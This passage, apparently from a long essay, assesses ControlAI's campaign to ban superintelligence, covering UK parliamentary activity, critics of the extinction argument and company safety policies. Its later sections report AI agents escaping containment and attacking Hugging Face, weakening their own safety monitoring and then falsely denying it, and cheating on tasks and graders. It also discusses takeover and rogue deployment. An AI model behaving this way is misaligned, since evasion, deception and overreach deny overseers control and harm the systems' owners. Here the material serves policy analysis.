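Six days later the subject reached the main chamber of the Commons. Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP and one of the first names on ControlAI's list, had obtained time from the Backbench Business Committee, which chooses subjects for debate on behalf of ordinary MPs. He planned to call for binding rules on the most powerful systems, limits on developing "runaway machine intelligence", and the use of Britain's G20 presidency to seek international cooperation. Davies (2026) previewed the debate in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, giving the date as 19 November and describing it as the first debate on regulating advanced AI in the Commons chamber.

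The date of the debate is unclear. On 26 October, Mansfield (2026) announced in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* that Lake would hold a debate on the same subject that evening. If it had gone ahead in the chamber, the November debate could not have been the first. Either the House postponed it, which seems more likely, or it took place in Westminster Hall, a secondary debating room where the committee had earlier agreed to hold a debate on advanced AI. A backbench debate does not change the law, and neither article is evidence of what the minister said in reply, because both appeared before the debates they describe.

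On 18 November, the day before Lake's debate, the Commons business committee published a report calling for an AI safety bill. Select committees like this one have members from several parties and cannot legislate, but the government normally has to respond to their reports. The recommendation is closer to the campaign statement than to Sobel's bill. A government could pass an AI safety bill that required testing but still let companies try to build superintelligence.

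### The government's position

Ministers have not dismissed the subject. In a written answer in December 2025, the junior minister Kanishka Narayan said there was considerable debate and uncertainty about superintelligence but that the possibility "must be taken seriously" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Baroness Lloyd of Effra began her reply to Lord Hunt in January with what advanced AI could do for science, public services and growth.

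In July the government was still emphasising growth. Asked in the Lords about AI legislation, it pointed to a forthcoming bill on regulation for growth and to the work of the AI Security Institute, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Burnham's new government then gave the minister for AI a seat at cabinet meetings, which Berger and Sobel welcomed. In September it said that Sobel's bill was not the right approach, but Figueiredo reported that it remained open to narrower measures against national security risks.

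The UK government has not settled what its AI rules should be. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that in October it was struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. Burnham has said that Britain is "uniquely positioned" to broker international cooperation on AI. The campaigners say something similar, but they want that cooperation to produce a ban, which Burnham has not endorsed.

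ControlAI has had little direct access to the ministers who make these decisions. Using official disclosures from late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza and the co-author counted at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the AI industry or its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. At the technology department alone, industry had 314 meetings, nearly nine times as many as everyone else combined, and ControlAI had none. Many of these meetings must have been about investment or data centres rather than safety, and the two authors accept that meeting companies is part of a minister's job. Still, the difference in access helps explain how a campaign can do well among backbenchers and peers while government policy stays much the same.

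### What ControlAI can take credit for

Some of this would not have happened without ControlAI. Its staff wrote the bill, advised on the kill-switch amendment and collected the signatures. Lord Hunt opened the January debate by thanking the group for its support, according to Parallel Parliament. Fairfax and Lake had both signed the campaign statement, but it is unclear from their signatures who first thought of holding a debate.

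ControlAI deserves less credit for the general rise in concern. Labour made its manifesto promise months before the briefings began. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent it was testing had broken out of a secure area and attacked another company, Hugging Face. Berger was astonished at how little attention this received. By November agents had also breached government systems in Australia and the United States, and Lake was citing these cases in support of regulation. Legislators who followed the news had reasons to worry even without a briefing. The incidents probably also made the briefings more persuasive, so the two influences are hard to separate.

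The business committee's report is even weaker evidence of ControlAI's influence, because select committees hear from many witnesses and plenty of organisations that do not want a ban have asked for an AI bill.

lgonza and the co-author argue that ControlAI was clearly the major contributor to parliamentarians speaking out, because so many have acknowledged the risk of extinction only in the UK, where it has campaigned hardest. That is reasonable as far as it goes. Before the campaign they could find only one serving legislator anywhere, the American congressman Ted Lieu, who had signed a statement on the subject, though they admit that their search was not exhaustive. But London is also where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, and Britain held the first AI safety summit and set up one of the first government institutes to study advanced AI. Its politicians may have been unusually ready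 to listen.

### Canada, the United States and Germany

ControlAI has used the same method abroad with very few people. In Canada, one employee met 100 lawmakers in about nine months. lgonza and the co-author also give an earlier figure of 89 in about six months, so either the pace then fell sharply or the time periods are imprecise. They say the meetings led to several parliamentary hearings on the risks of superintelligence, and ControlAI has since begun a Canadian campaign for a ban.

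At least some of the hearings in Ottawa had another origin. The House of Commons ethics committee heard evidence on AI on 26 January 2026 under a motion it had adopted on 17 September 2025, according to the House of Commons of Canada's *Evidence* (2026). By the evaluation's dates, ControlAI had been working in Canada for only a month or two when the committee adopted the motion. ControlAI's briefings may have influenced whom committees invited and what members asked, and Leahy and Alfour testified to a Commons committee in December 2025. The briefings are less likely to have caused the ethics committee to take up AI.

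ControlAI's American operation was smaller relative to its task. In about nine months, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff briefed 18 members of Congress in person, about 3 per cent of the 535 voting members. They also briefed aides at more than 90 congressional offices. Aides often decide what a member reads, but a meeting with an aide does not commit the member to anything. These figures date from May 2026, soon after Leahy took over the American work.

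ControlAI has not published comparable numbers for Germany, and it would be too early to judge the campaign there even if it had.

### The comparison with eight other campaigns

Only lgonza and a co-author have systematically tried to judge whether the British results are impressive. They compared ControlAI with eight other campaigns on people recruited, time taken, staff employed and starting advantages. The table gives their totals. They calculated the annual rates for ControlAI, the People's Pledge and Zero Hour, and the other rates are the totals divided by the number of years.

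| Campaign | Cause | Who signed up | Period | Parliamentarians a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | A climate change law | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 118 |
| ControlAI | Binding regulation of powerful AI | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | 94 |
| People's Pledge | A referendum on EU membership | 87 MPs | 12 months | 87 |
| Zero Hour | A climate and nature bill | 192 MPs and 54 peers | 5.5 years | 45 |
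| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | Opposition to net zero policies | About 50 | 3 years | 17 |
| Conservative Environment Network | Environmental principles | More than 130 MPs at its peak | 15 years | 9 |
| Results UK | International development | More than 375 parliamentarians | 40 years | 9 |
| Palestine Solidarity Campaign | Palestinian rights | 1,152 local councillors | 2 months | None |
| Greenpeace's Climate Vote | Climate policy | 223,737 voters | 12 months | None |

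They conclude that ControlAI's campaign was among the fastest and most efficient in recent British politics, at about 31 parliamentarians a year for each adviser. They also stress that it started with fewer advantages than earlier campaigns. Boris Johnson signed the People's Pledge within ten days of its launch, and 61 per cent of the public already wanted a referendum. The Big Ask had the support of the singer Thom Yorke and about 200,000 letter-writers. ControlAI had no insiders among its founders and no celebrity supporters, and few MPs had heard of its subject.

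However, ControlAI's overall rate of 94 supporters a year makes it compare too favourably with the Big Ask and the People's Pledge, because it includes peers and members of the devolved legislatures, whereas those campaigns counted only MPs. ControlAI had recruited 46 or 47 MPs in 16 months, or about 35 a year. Zero Hour recruited MPs at about the same rate, with 192 over five and a half years, while the People's Pledge recruited 87 a year and the Big Ask 118. The 16-month figure also slightly understates the campaign's length, since ControlAI dates its first briefings to November 2024. Counting from then lowers its overall rate to about 85 a year.

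The efficiency figure is just as sensitive. Zero Hour recruited 45 parliamentarians a year with one or two people working on Parliament, or between 22 and 45 per person. ControlAI's 31 per person is better if Zero Hour had two such people and worse if it had one. Matching an established climate campaign on such an unfamiliar subject is still a good result.

The campaigns' requests are also hard to compare. The evaluation rates ControlAI's request as a high commitment because it asks politicians to publicly support a specific and somewhat controversial policy. That underrates how easily a Labour MP could sign a call for the government to keep Labour's promise. The evaluation rates the Big Ask's parliamentary motion as a lesser commitment because signing a motion only adds a name to a list, but much the same is true of ControlAI's campaign statement. The September 2026 letter was harder to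 sign, but it came after the evaluation.

The evaluation's largest claim is that further funding for ControlAI is among the most cost-effective ways to spend money for people who take extinction from superintelligence seriously. Its comparison cannot support this, even if every figure in the table is correct, because it measures staff rather than cost, and signatures rather than laws or any reduction in the risk. It also doesn't compare ControlAI with other ways of reducing that risk, such as technical research or lobbying for weaker rules.

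The authors acknowledge the gap between signatures and policy, where they say many campaigns stall. For example, the government of the day put a climate bill in its programme 18 months after the Big Ask launched, and Parliament passed it two years later. The government turned down ControlAI's bill about 21 months after the group began its briefings.

They are not independent of ControlAI, though they do not say that anyone commissioned the evaluation. Both belong to the Torchbearer Community, a volunteer group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found. ControlAI also supplied data and commented on a draft. The evaluators disclose all this, call it an obvious potential conflict of interest, and invite criticism by publishing their method and sources. Their counts are useful because other people can check many of them, but their recommendation to donors deserves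 less weight.

### Money, influencers and Conjecture's reputation

Critics have also questioned the campaigners' funding and their use of online influencers. The *Washington Post* covered both subjects in April 2026. ControlAI openly relies on donations, and lgonza and their co-author list its work with content creators among its strengths. They think campaigns that change the law usually need public support as well as briefings.

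ControlAI depends on donations, so its donors could influence what it asks for. The ban it wants has no obvious commercial beneficiary, since the largest AI companies would lose the most from it. But donors can also act on their convictions, and legislators are entitled to know who funds a group that lobbies them. The same applies even more strongly to lobbying by the companies on the other side, which have far more money and far better access to ministers.

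Influencers contributed less to the campaign's parliamentary support in Britain than their use might suggest. If online audiences had produced that support, many of the signatures should have come from constituents' emails, but the evaluation credits those emails with ten at most. Influencers could matter more in future, because a politician who gets hundreds of emails after a popular video may mistake them for settled public opinion when most of the senders first heard the argument that week.

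In June 2023, anonymous authors using the name Omega published a long critique of Conjecture on the Effective Altruism Forum. They thought the company's research was poor, its leaders had little research experience, and it had no clear plan to keep the pursuit of profit from overriding safety. They also accused Leahy and the company of misrepresenting themselves to outsiders, and advised Conjecture to stop approaching important people such as policymakers on its own initiative.

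Conjecture had partly answered the concern about profit a year earlier, when it said that its founders kept complete control despite having outside investors. That concern no longer matters because Conjecture closed in 2026, and the quality of its research has little bearing on whether superintelligence is dangerous or whether a bill is well drafted. The charge of misrepresentation is more relevant, because legislators with no technical training have to take much of a briefing on trust. The errors in the first version of *The Compendium* and in the introduction to *A Narrow Path* are a reason to check what the campaigners say, although Leahy and his colleagues corrected some of those in *The Compendium* when readers pointed them out.

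The advice about policymakers reflects a disagreement over strategy. Omega feared that one small company would give governments a distorted picture of what researchers in the field believe. Leahy thinks the rest of the field had already done so by warning of extinction while advising against a ban. Under the DIP, ControlAI's staff and any volunteer who takes the Torchbearer Community's training are to approach every legislator they can reach, which is close to the opposite of what Omega recommended.

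## Critics who think the extinction argument is mistaken

Some critics accept that AI may become very capable but see no good reason to expect it to escape human control and kill everyone. A reader called Meme Machine argued this in detail on LessWrong, in the thread where Leahy and colleagues announced *The Compendium*. Meme Machine thought that *The Compendium*'s account of catastrophe relied on an outdated picture of AI. Other readers answered some of Meme Machine's objections at length but left others mostly unanswered.

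### Armies, coups and copies

*The Compendium* holds that people could not control something far more powerful than themselves. Meme Machine replied that weaker parties control stronger ones all the time. The armed forces of most countries could overthrow the civilian government, and coups do happen, but most countries do not face constant attempts. Governments keep this control even though they did not raise their generals and cannot read or edit their minds. Developers have far more influence over an AI.

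Another reader answered that an army is not a single agent. An American general who ordered troops to storm the Capitol would need most of a division to obey. Each soldier would know that the order was illegal, that it would fail unless the others followed it, and that the others were making the same calculation. Each soldier's safest choice would be to report the general. In a country where coups have often succeeded, soldiers have more reason to fear a general who might win, which partly explains why some countries have repeated coups.

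This explains civilian control better than Meme Machine does, but a third reader asked why the same obstacles would not restrain AIs, since a billion copies of a future model would also have to coordinate, avoid detection and hold on to power afterwards. They might find it easier to get what they wanted lawfully. One reply was that copies of a model share the same weights and probably have very similar values, and that a developer can retrain them all at once, so it makes more sense to treat them as one agent than to treat a nation as one. Another was that people's labour would lose its value once AIs did everything more cheaply, so AIs would gain little from trading with people and might gain something by taking their land. One reader argued that anyone who expects AIs to obey the law even when breaking it would work better is assuming that somebody has nearly solved alignment.

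The replies are more convincing, up to a point. Soldiers hesitate to rebel because they cannot rely on one another, and AIs that are copies of each other would have much less of that doubt. But the copies could all be willing to obey just as they could all be willing to rebel. Easy coordination makes it matter more whether the AIs would rebel, but it doesn't show whether they would, and the comparison with armies cannot settle that for either side.

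The third reader expected AIs to end up with most of the world's wealth and power anyway, through a fast but lawful transition. People might keep up by enhancing their own minds, or retain a role in society through law, custom and trade. This is an alternative to sudden extinction, but it will not reassure anyone who mainly fears losing control, since the reader thought human influence might decline "quite far".

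Another reader objected to the comparison with the animals that humans have wiped out, because people also began to value animals as they became more intelligent. They built zoos and nature reserves, and some are now trying to bring back the mammoth. The reader did not conclude that a superintelligence would be kind, but advised dropping the comparison and arguing that a superintelligence would disempower people and might have reasons to kill them. This is good advice, because a comparison that fits both kindness and extinction is weak evidence for either.

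### The cockpit and the coffee robot

Meme Machine, one reader, argued that people might be able to control a powerful AI, just as a small person can drive an enormous dump truck from the cockpit. If the AI's goals centred on protecting certain people or giving them control, Meme Machine saw no reason why it would suddenly kill them, especially since AIs already understand the nuances of commands. Another reader suggested that people might exercise control through a constitution, a written set of principles with rules for settling conflicts between people's values and for amending itself. Developers would then not have to reconcile everybody's values beforehand, which *The Compendium* treats as part of alignment.

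A truck turns when its driver turns the wheel because engineers connected the two, but nobody knows how to build such a connection into a neural network. Developers train it to follow instructions and then test whether it does, but the training does not always carry over to new settings. A commenter in the thread cited three papers from 2024, one of them the commenter's own, on agents built from chatbots. The papers found that a model that refuses to explain how to do something harmful may still do it when given the tools. A sceptic answered that Anthropic's Sonnet 3.5 had refused in 85 per cent of cases, and suggested that weaker models failed to understand the consequences. The commenter agreed that smarter models did better but still found the gap worrying.

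Present AIs have something like a set of controls that lets people steer them, and it mostly works. Meme Machine assumes that these controls will keep working when the AI is far more capable than the person using them. *The Compendium* assumes that they will not, and neither has shown its assumption to be true.

Meme Machine makes a stronger argument about goals. In Open Source Initiative's *Episode 3*, a podcast transcript, Leahy illustrates the danger with a robot sent to fetch coffee. It runs through a wall and over his cat, throws his grandmother aside, and fights him off when he tries to reach the off switch, because it cannot fetch coffee once it is switched off. Meme Machine traces this kind of argument to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who worried about an extremely competent machine with a badly specified goal. Language models, however, usually take account of a request's unstated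 assumptions, and they do not pursue one objective regardless of the consequences.

The coffee robot is wrong as a description of chatbots. Leahy has a better argument, which does not require a system to be obsessed with one goal. A chess program whose only goal is to win will still rate a queen above a pawn, because a queen gives it more options. Money, computing power and staying switched on are useful for most purposes in the same way, so a capable system might seek them without anyone telling it to. This applies to any system that plans towards outcomes, even if it has many goals and pursues none of them single-mindedly. The argument is a poor fit for a chatbot that answers questions, but it suits an agent that works for hours to finish a task rather better.

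Another commenter worried that the good behaviour of language models could break down. In this account, a model first learns to imitate all kinds of characters, including the rogue AIs of science fiction, and developers then train it not to play the bad ones. A malicious prompt or a chance resemblance to some story might lead it to play one anyway, even if the model has no fixed goal.

### What chaos rules out

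Meme Machine also disliked the comparison with chess, which is perfectly predictable. Much of the world is chaotic, meaning that tiny errors of measurement grow until they ruin a forecast, as happens with three bodies orbiting one another. If the error doubles at a steady rate, a forecast stays useful for a time

T = d × log₂(E/e)

where d is the doubling time, e is the error at the start and E is the largest error the forecaster can tolerate. Measuring a thousand times more accurately adds only about ten doubling times. If errors double every two days, that is twenty more days, and the next thousandfold improvement buys just another twenty. A superintelligence would face the same formula.

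The objection is right that chaos limits prediction, but winning seldom requires much prediction. A strong poker player beats a weak one over enough hands without foreseeing the cards, and pilots correct for gusts of wind as they come, without forecasting every one. An AI would only have to handle surprises better than the people opposing it, who face the same chaos. Chaos does make it less plausible that a superintelligence could work out a flawless plan years in advance, and it gives some hope that a plot would go wrong early enough for people to notice.

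### Leahy's debates with Hotz and Verdon

In 2023 Leahy debated George Hotz, a programmer known for breaking the security of the iPhone and the PlayStation 3. Hotz agreed that machines would pass human intelligence and that intelligence is very dangerous, though he most feared a few people having it to themselves. By the end of the debate he also accepted that a powerful optimiser, a system that is very good at steering towards an outcome, would seek power, but he did not think it would get any. He said that he seeks power himself and that there are people at every corner trying to stop him.

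The main question in the debate was whether many AIs would hold one another in check. Hotz said that an AI a hundred times smarter than any that then existed could break into Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and take all the chips, but not if Azure had an equally powerful AI checking its security. This works only if no AI gets far ahead of the rest. Hotz thought that a new algorithm might give somebody a tenfold advantage but not a millionfold one, and running a company had taught him that discoveries take years to turn into products. Leahy called a sudden jump unlikely but would not rule it out. He pointed out that human brains are only three or four times the size of chimpanzees' brains and have much the same structure, yet only humans have been to the moon. A year later he was more confident, and expected superintelligence within about six months of AGI.

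Even a perfect balance among AIs would not protect people unless some of the AIs were on their side. Leahy expected the AIs to fight or cooperate with one another and leave humans out. Hotz at first said an AI would be loyal to whoever owned the computer and developed the software, but later said he would treat his AI as a friend and let it be free. Leahy replied that if Hotz could tell him how to make an AI care about people, the problem would be solved. Hotz doubted that this was possible and said he would treat his AI as an equal and "hope for the best". Leahy won this part of the argument, because Hotz had no method for making an AI friendly. Neither had evidence that could settle how fast one AI might pull ahead of the others.

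Guillaume Verdon disagreed with Leahy more thoroughly. Under the name Beff Jezos, he founded effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement for faster growth and technological progress. Machine Learning Street Talk published their three-hour debate in February 2024 as *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer*. They spent most of the first hour on whether to ban any technology at all, with digressions on leaded petrol, dangerous aliens and a hypothetical device that destroys the universe.

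Leahy and Verdon disagreed mainly about timing. More than two and a half hours into the discussion, Leahy compared technological progress to rolling a die repeatedly. Without a plan to stop rolling or to remove the bad faces, he said, "eventually you roll death". Verdon agreed that institutions needed improving but thought it was far too early. When Leahy asked how anyone would know when the time was right, Verdon said only that it was not now.

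Leahy is right about the die unless people learn fast enough to reduce the risk of each roll, in which case Verdon is right. If every roll carries a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, the chance of surviving a hundred rolls is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent, and the chance of surviving three hundred is about 5 per cent. But if people learn enough from each roll to halve the risk of the next, their chance of surviving forever is about 98 per cent.

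Viewers disagreed about who had argued better. *My thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor Leahy debate*, notes by a viewer unimpressed with both men, called the die a straw man because people can keep developing AI and slow down when they see a reason to. The viewer thought worrying about a dangerous AI now was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. A commenter replied that if a comet had a one-in-ten chance of hitting the Earth in a hundred years, nobody would wait until it was about to hit to act.

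The viewer also complained that Leahy had assumed his conclusion. Leahy explained afterwards that he asks conditional questions on purpose, because there is no point in arguing about the danger with an opponent who would oppose restrictions even on a technology that really was that dangerous. This is a sensible way to find out where two people disagree, but it took up most of the three hours and gave the audience little reason to believe in the danger. *On the debate between Jezos and Leahy*, which is more favorable to Leahy, describes the two men's views of how the world works as remarkably similar whenever Verdon kept to his more moderate claims.

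In another debate, the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach offered Leahy a different kind of objection. According to the episode notes from Machine Learning Street Talk, Bach thinks that general intelligence comes from civilisations, not individuals, and that AGI may become part of everything, including human minds and bodies. In that case, there might be no separate machines for people to lose to. But Bach's view leaves open whether humans or AGI would have more power after such a merger.

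### Slow institutions and resilience

Other critics concede more about AI's importance. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative, but they think its effects will be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by how fast AI improves. They sort opinions by how seriously people take AI's potential and how seriously they take the bottlenecks between a capability and its effects. People who take the potential seriously but ignore the bottlenecks believe that a superintelligence would overcome all of them. Kapoor et al. call this belief technological determinism and find it among the heads of AI companies. Leahy makes the same assumption, although he wants the opposite policy from those executives.

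Much of the evidence for slow change comes from fields where mistakes are dangerous. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the 2025 essay in which Narayanan and Kapoor first made the argument at length, found that organisations in these fields still mostly use simple statistical models, decades behind the state of the art. They have good reason to be cautious. For example, the medical software company Epic had a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

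This objection challenges a step that *The Compendium* covers only briefly, from an AI that can do anything to an AI that achieves its goals. Someone has to connect the AI to the factory, the power grid or the army, and the people in charge of these tend to be slow and careful.

But these bottlenecks mostly restrain people who ask permission. A hospital waits for trials before it adopts an AI, whereas an AI can break into the hospital's computers without being adopted. Slow adoption is good evidence about how soon AI will change medicine and much weaker evidence about what an uncontrolled AI could do. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, treats biosecurity as the most concrete catastrophic risk, and a group can release an engineered virus without any institution adopting it. The reply also argues that events have overtaken, or soon will overtake, some of the essay's predictions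 about AI's limits in forecasting and persuasion. If AI becomes very persuasive, human caution will be less of a bottleneck.

Kapoor and colleagues want a broad set of defences, of which alignment is only one, and they consider resilience the most neglected. AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter that carries their work, describes resilience as being able to react quickly to unforeseen effects rather than trying to predict or prevent every harm. It cites the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who has conceded that his 2021 predictions about AI's effects on society were mostly wrong, although his predictions about the technology itself were very accurate.

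Resilience works when a society survives the first disaster and can learn from it, but Leahy thinks a superintelligence would not allow a second try. If he is right, resilience cannot replace prevention, but it could still make his scenario less likely, because an AI trying to gain power would probably have to start by exploiting the same unpatched software and gullible officials as any other intruder.

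The two camps are closer on policy than they appear in debates. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, Kapoor et al. (2025) looked for agreement with *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and others in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. They agreed that alignment is unsolved, that AI should not control critical systems autonomously, and that governments should prevent AIs from improving themselves unmonitored. *A Narrow Path* proposes a stricter version of this last measure, a ban on AIs improving AIs.

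### The incidents of 2026 and METR's review

By 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune. They included the attack on Hugging Face and a breach of an Australian Medicare data portal. The prime minister called the breach "completely unacceptable", though he said its direct effects were minor. Four days later OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. ABC News reported that OpenAI thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

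The viewer who compared AI risk to overpopulation on Mars also said they would reconsider if an AI trained to collect diamonds in the video game *Minecraft* hacked its own computer instead. It would then probably be time to slow down. The 2026 cases come close to this. In *Big AI to humanity*, Butterick (2026) considers rogue-AI scenarios an unhelpful borrowing from science fiction, but grants that AIs were already hacking their way out of containers. Butterick expects a catastrophe to come from failed alignment rather than a malignant machine. Leahy thinks nearly the same, since he expects harm from an AI's indifference.

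The cases count against Meme Machine's confidence that an AI will follow orders it understands. They also make the coffee robot seem a little more plausible. If OpenAI's guess is right, the agents continued with a task past the point where a sensible employee would have stopped to ask.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a machine-made summary of the study, lists 44 incidents of misalignment and reports that 16 per cent of the agents' successes on hard tasks involved cheating. These findings do not show an AI that people were powerless to stop. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, in which an AI runs without its developer's permission, but could not make it very robust. The study did not cover subtler ways in which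 AIs might undermine human control.

METR has also checked Anthropic's account of its own models, and in May METR (2026) found that the company had not adequately supported its claim that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. Anthropic's next risk report, published in August, covers misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons, according to the guide *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. Anthropic raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi noted that the report also discusses an episode in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran unmonitored.

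On 20 October METR published its review of the misalignment rating. Its best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July, mainly because the models had limited capabilities and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it was not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

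The critics can fairly say that outside experts looked for a serious danger in the models of mid-2026 and did not find one. But METR's reason was that the models were weak, and that will not last. Models that are safe because they are weak become less safe with each improvement unless the safeguards improve too. This is a problem for anyone who expects people to stay in control of AI without further work.

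It is harder to draw conclusions about superintelligence from the year's incidents. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that nobody could control one with anything like current methods, and that the incidents were 90 per cent likely if that is true and 60 per cent likely if control is merely an unfinished piece of engineering. The odds then rise from 1 to 4 to 1.5 to 4, which raises the probability from 20 per cent to about 27. These figures are invented, but the change is small because careless containment and immature training explain most of what happened about as well as a deeper problem does. The incidents are much stronger evidence against the view that agents stay within their instructions by default, because if that were true, they should hardly have happened at all.

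A year without incidents would not have proved much about superintelligence either, since a far more capable system might behave well only while people could still correct it. It would be more informative to see whether the repairs last. OpenAI does not yet have an explanation for why its agents weakened their own monitoring. If it finds one, and the fix still holds in models several times as capable, Verdon's bet that people will learn in time starts to look reasonable.

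## Critics who accept the danger but prefer another course

Some people who think superintelligence could kill everyone still oppose a law against building it. Several run an AI laboratory, test its models or advise governments, which gives them more influence over AI than the campaigners have. Some want companies to promise to stop when their models become too dangerous. Others want an agreed slowdown, or want governments to deter one another by threatening to wreck any project that goes too far.

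### Promises to stop when a model becomes dangerous

In 2023, METR proposed responsible scaling policies, the voluntary commitments that ControlAI campaigned against at Bletchley. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024, updated December 2025) describes how they work. A company first names an ability that could cause severe harm. Anthropic's policy, for example, named the ability to help someone who has an undergraduate science degree make and use a biological weapon. The company then tests its models for that ability and tries to draw out their best performance, so that a dangerous model is not judged safe because it underperformed.

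If a model reaches the threshold, the company has to protect its weights from theft and keep users from misusing it. A company that cannot do this must not release the model, and the stricter policies also require it to stop development. Under OpenAI's policy, a model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development.

ControlAI objected in 2023 that these policies let companies keep scaling by default. In an essay that October, Leahy and Alfour also accused people in AI safety of recommending milder measures in public when they privately wanted AGI stopped.

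Paul Christiano, whose research centre gave rise to METR, defended the policies the same month. He thought a long, well-enforced global pause would reduce the risk further if the world were united behind it. It was not, but he thought good policies could still reduce the risk a great deal, though he wanted regulation as well. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, argued that the policies were a better kind of pause because they can state what triggers a halt and what ends it, while a call to stop now leaves open when work may resume.

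*The Compendium* asked what the full plan was once a company had found something dangerous. Suppose a laboratory stops because its tests show that its new model can do AI research by itself. Its rivals may be three months behind, with higher thresholds for stopping or worse tests. Somebody has to warn them, make them stop too, and decide when anyone may start again, and one company's policy cannot do any of this. Christiano could fairly reply that he had asked for regulation too, but then most of the safety has to come from the regulation.

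In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release because it was so good at cyberattacks, and later released a scaled-back version, Fable 5. Defenders of these policies had said the company would hold back if it found a danger. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, was more concerned with what followed. The American government set up voluntary reviews of new models and used export controls to keep foreigners from using Mythos and Fable 5. Miotti objects that such measures treat AI as a weapon that people use and do not address a system that acts on its own.

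The policies have spread since 2023, but by December 2025 only twelve of the twenty companies that had agreed to publish one had done so. Eight of the twelve stated conditions for halting development, while Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI stated none. Only Google DeepMind, Naver and xAI directly covered misalignment or loss of control, the danger that worries the campaigners most. The rest concentrated on misuse and automated research.

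The defenders were right that voluntary promises could lead to law. California now requires large developers to publish a safety policy and comply with it. But each company still chooses its own thresholds and can revise them. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to stop training unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind. It told TIME that halting alone made little sense while competitors continued. The question in *The Compendium* implied something similar, that a company cannot keep a promise to stop unless something also stops its competitors.

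### Amodei's proposal to pace the frontier

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, used to see little point in slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, and that a pause then would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now wants to slow down because AI has begun to speed up the building of its successors, and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face behaved like a devoted collective, sacrificing themselves for the group and trying to hack the program that graded them. He worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

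His plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so they could check its safety work and report incidents. Anthropic has already committed to this. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

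In November Amodei also proposed that companies be required to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly better model to improve the next one. *A Narrow Path* would ban AIs from improving AIs, while this rule would only delay it. He also wants governments to be able to block the release of a dangerous model and its use inside the company. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment and postponed training its next base model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*.

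Amodei still opposes a halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might develop powerful AI first and because he thinks people can build AI safely. He rejects the comparison of AI development to a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. Leahy used almost the same image against Verdon, but he also wanted to remove the bad faces from the die. Amodei and Leahy disagree about whether a careful company can eliminate the bad outcomes while it continues to develop AI.

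The plan would gain little time, at least in its present form. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated its effects for the AI Futures Project, giving medians of wide ranges. A wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and covering every improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay these by about two weeks and four weeks respectively, and postponing the training run would delay dangerous abilities by two or three days.

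The delays are short partly because a company can keep doing research with its previous model while it waits. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk, but on these figures his speed limit provides less than half a year. The rest would have to come from the wider agreements, which do not exist yet.

Others doubt that Amodei is the right person to set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race is dangerous but does not think the industry should police itself. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a newsletter from the same day, Karpf noted that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. Amodei had compared the outside evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Karpf replied that bank supervisors matter because the government can punish the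 bank. This is a good objection to Anthropic's voluntary step but a weaker one to the law Amodei proposed in November.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to the strategy behind the plan. Amodei says that a successful, careful company pulls its competitors towards better practices, though he admits that being in front also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks even Anthropic's best practices are far from adequate for superintelligence, so spreading them does not justify a faster race.

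### Delaying superintelligence until 2040

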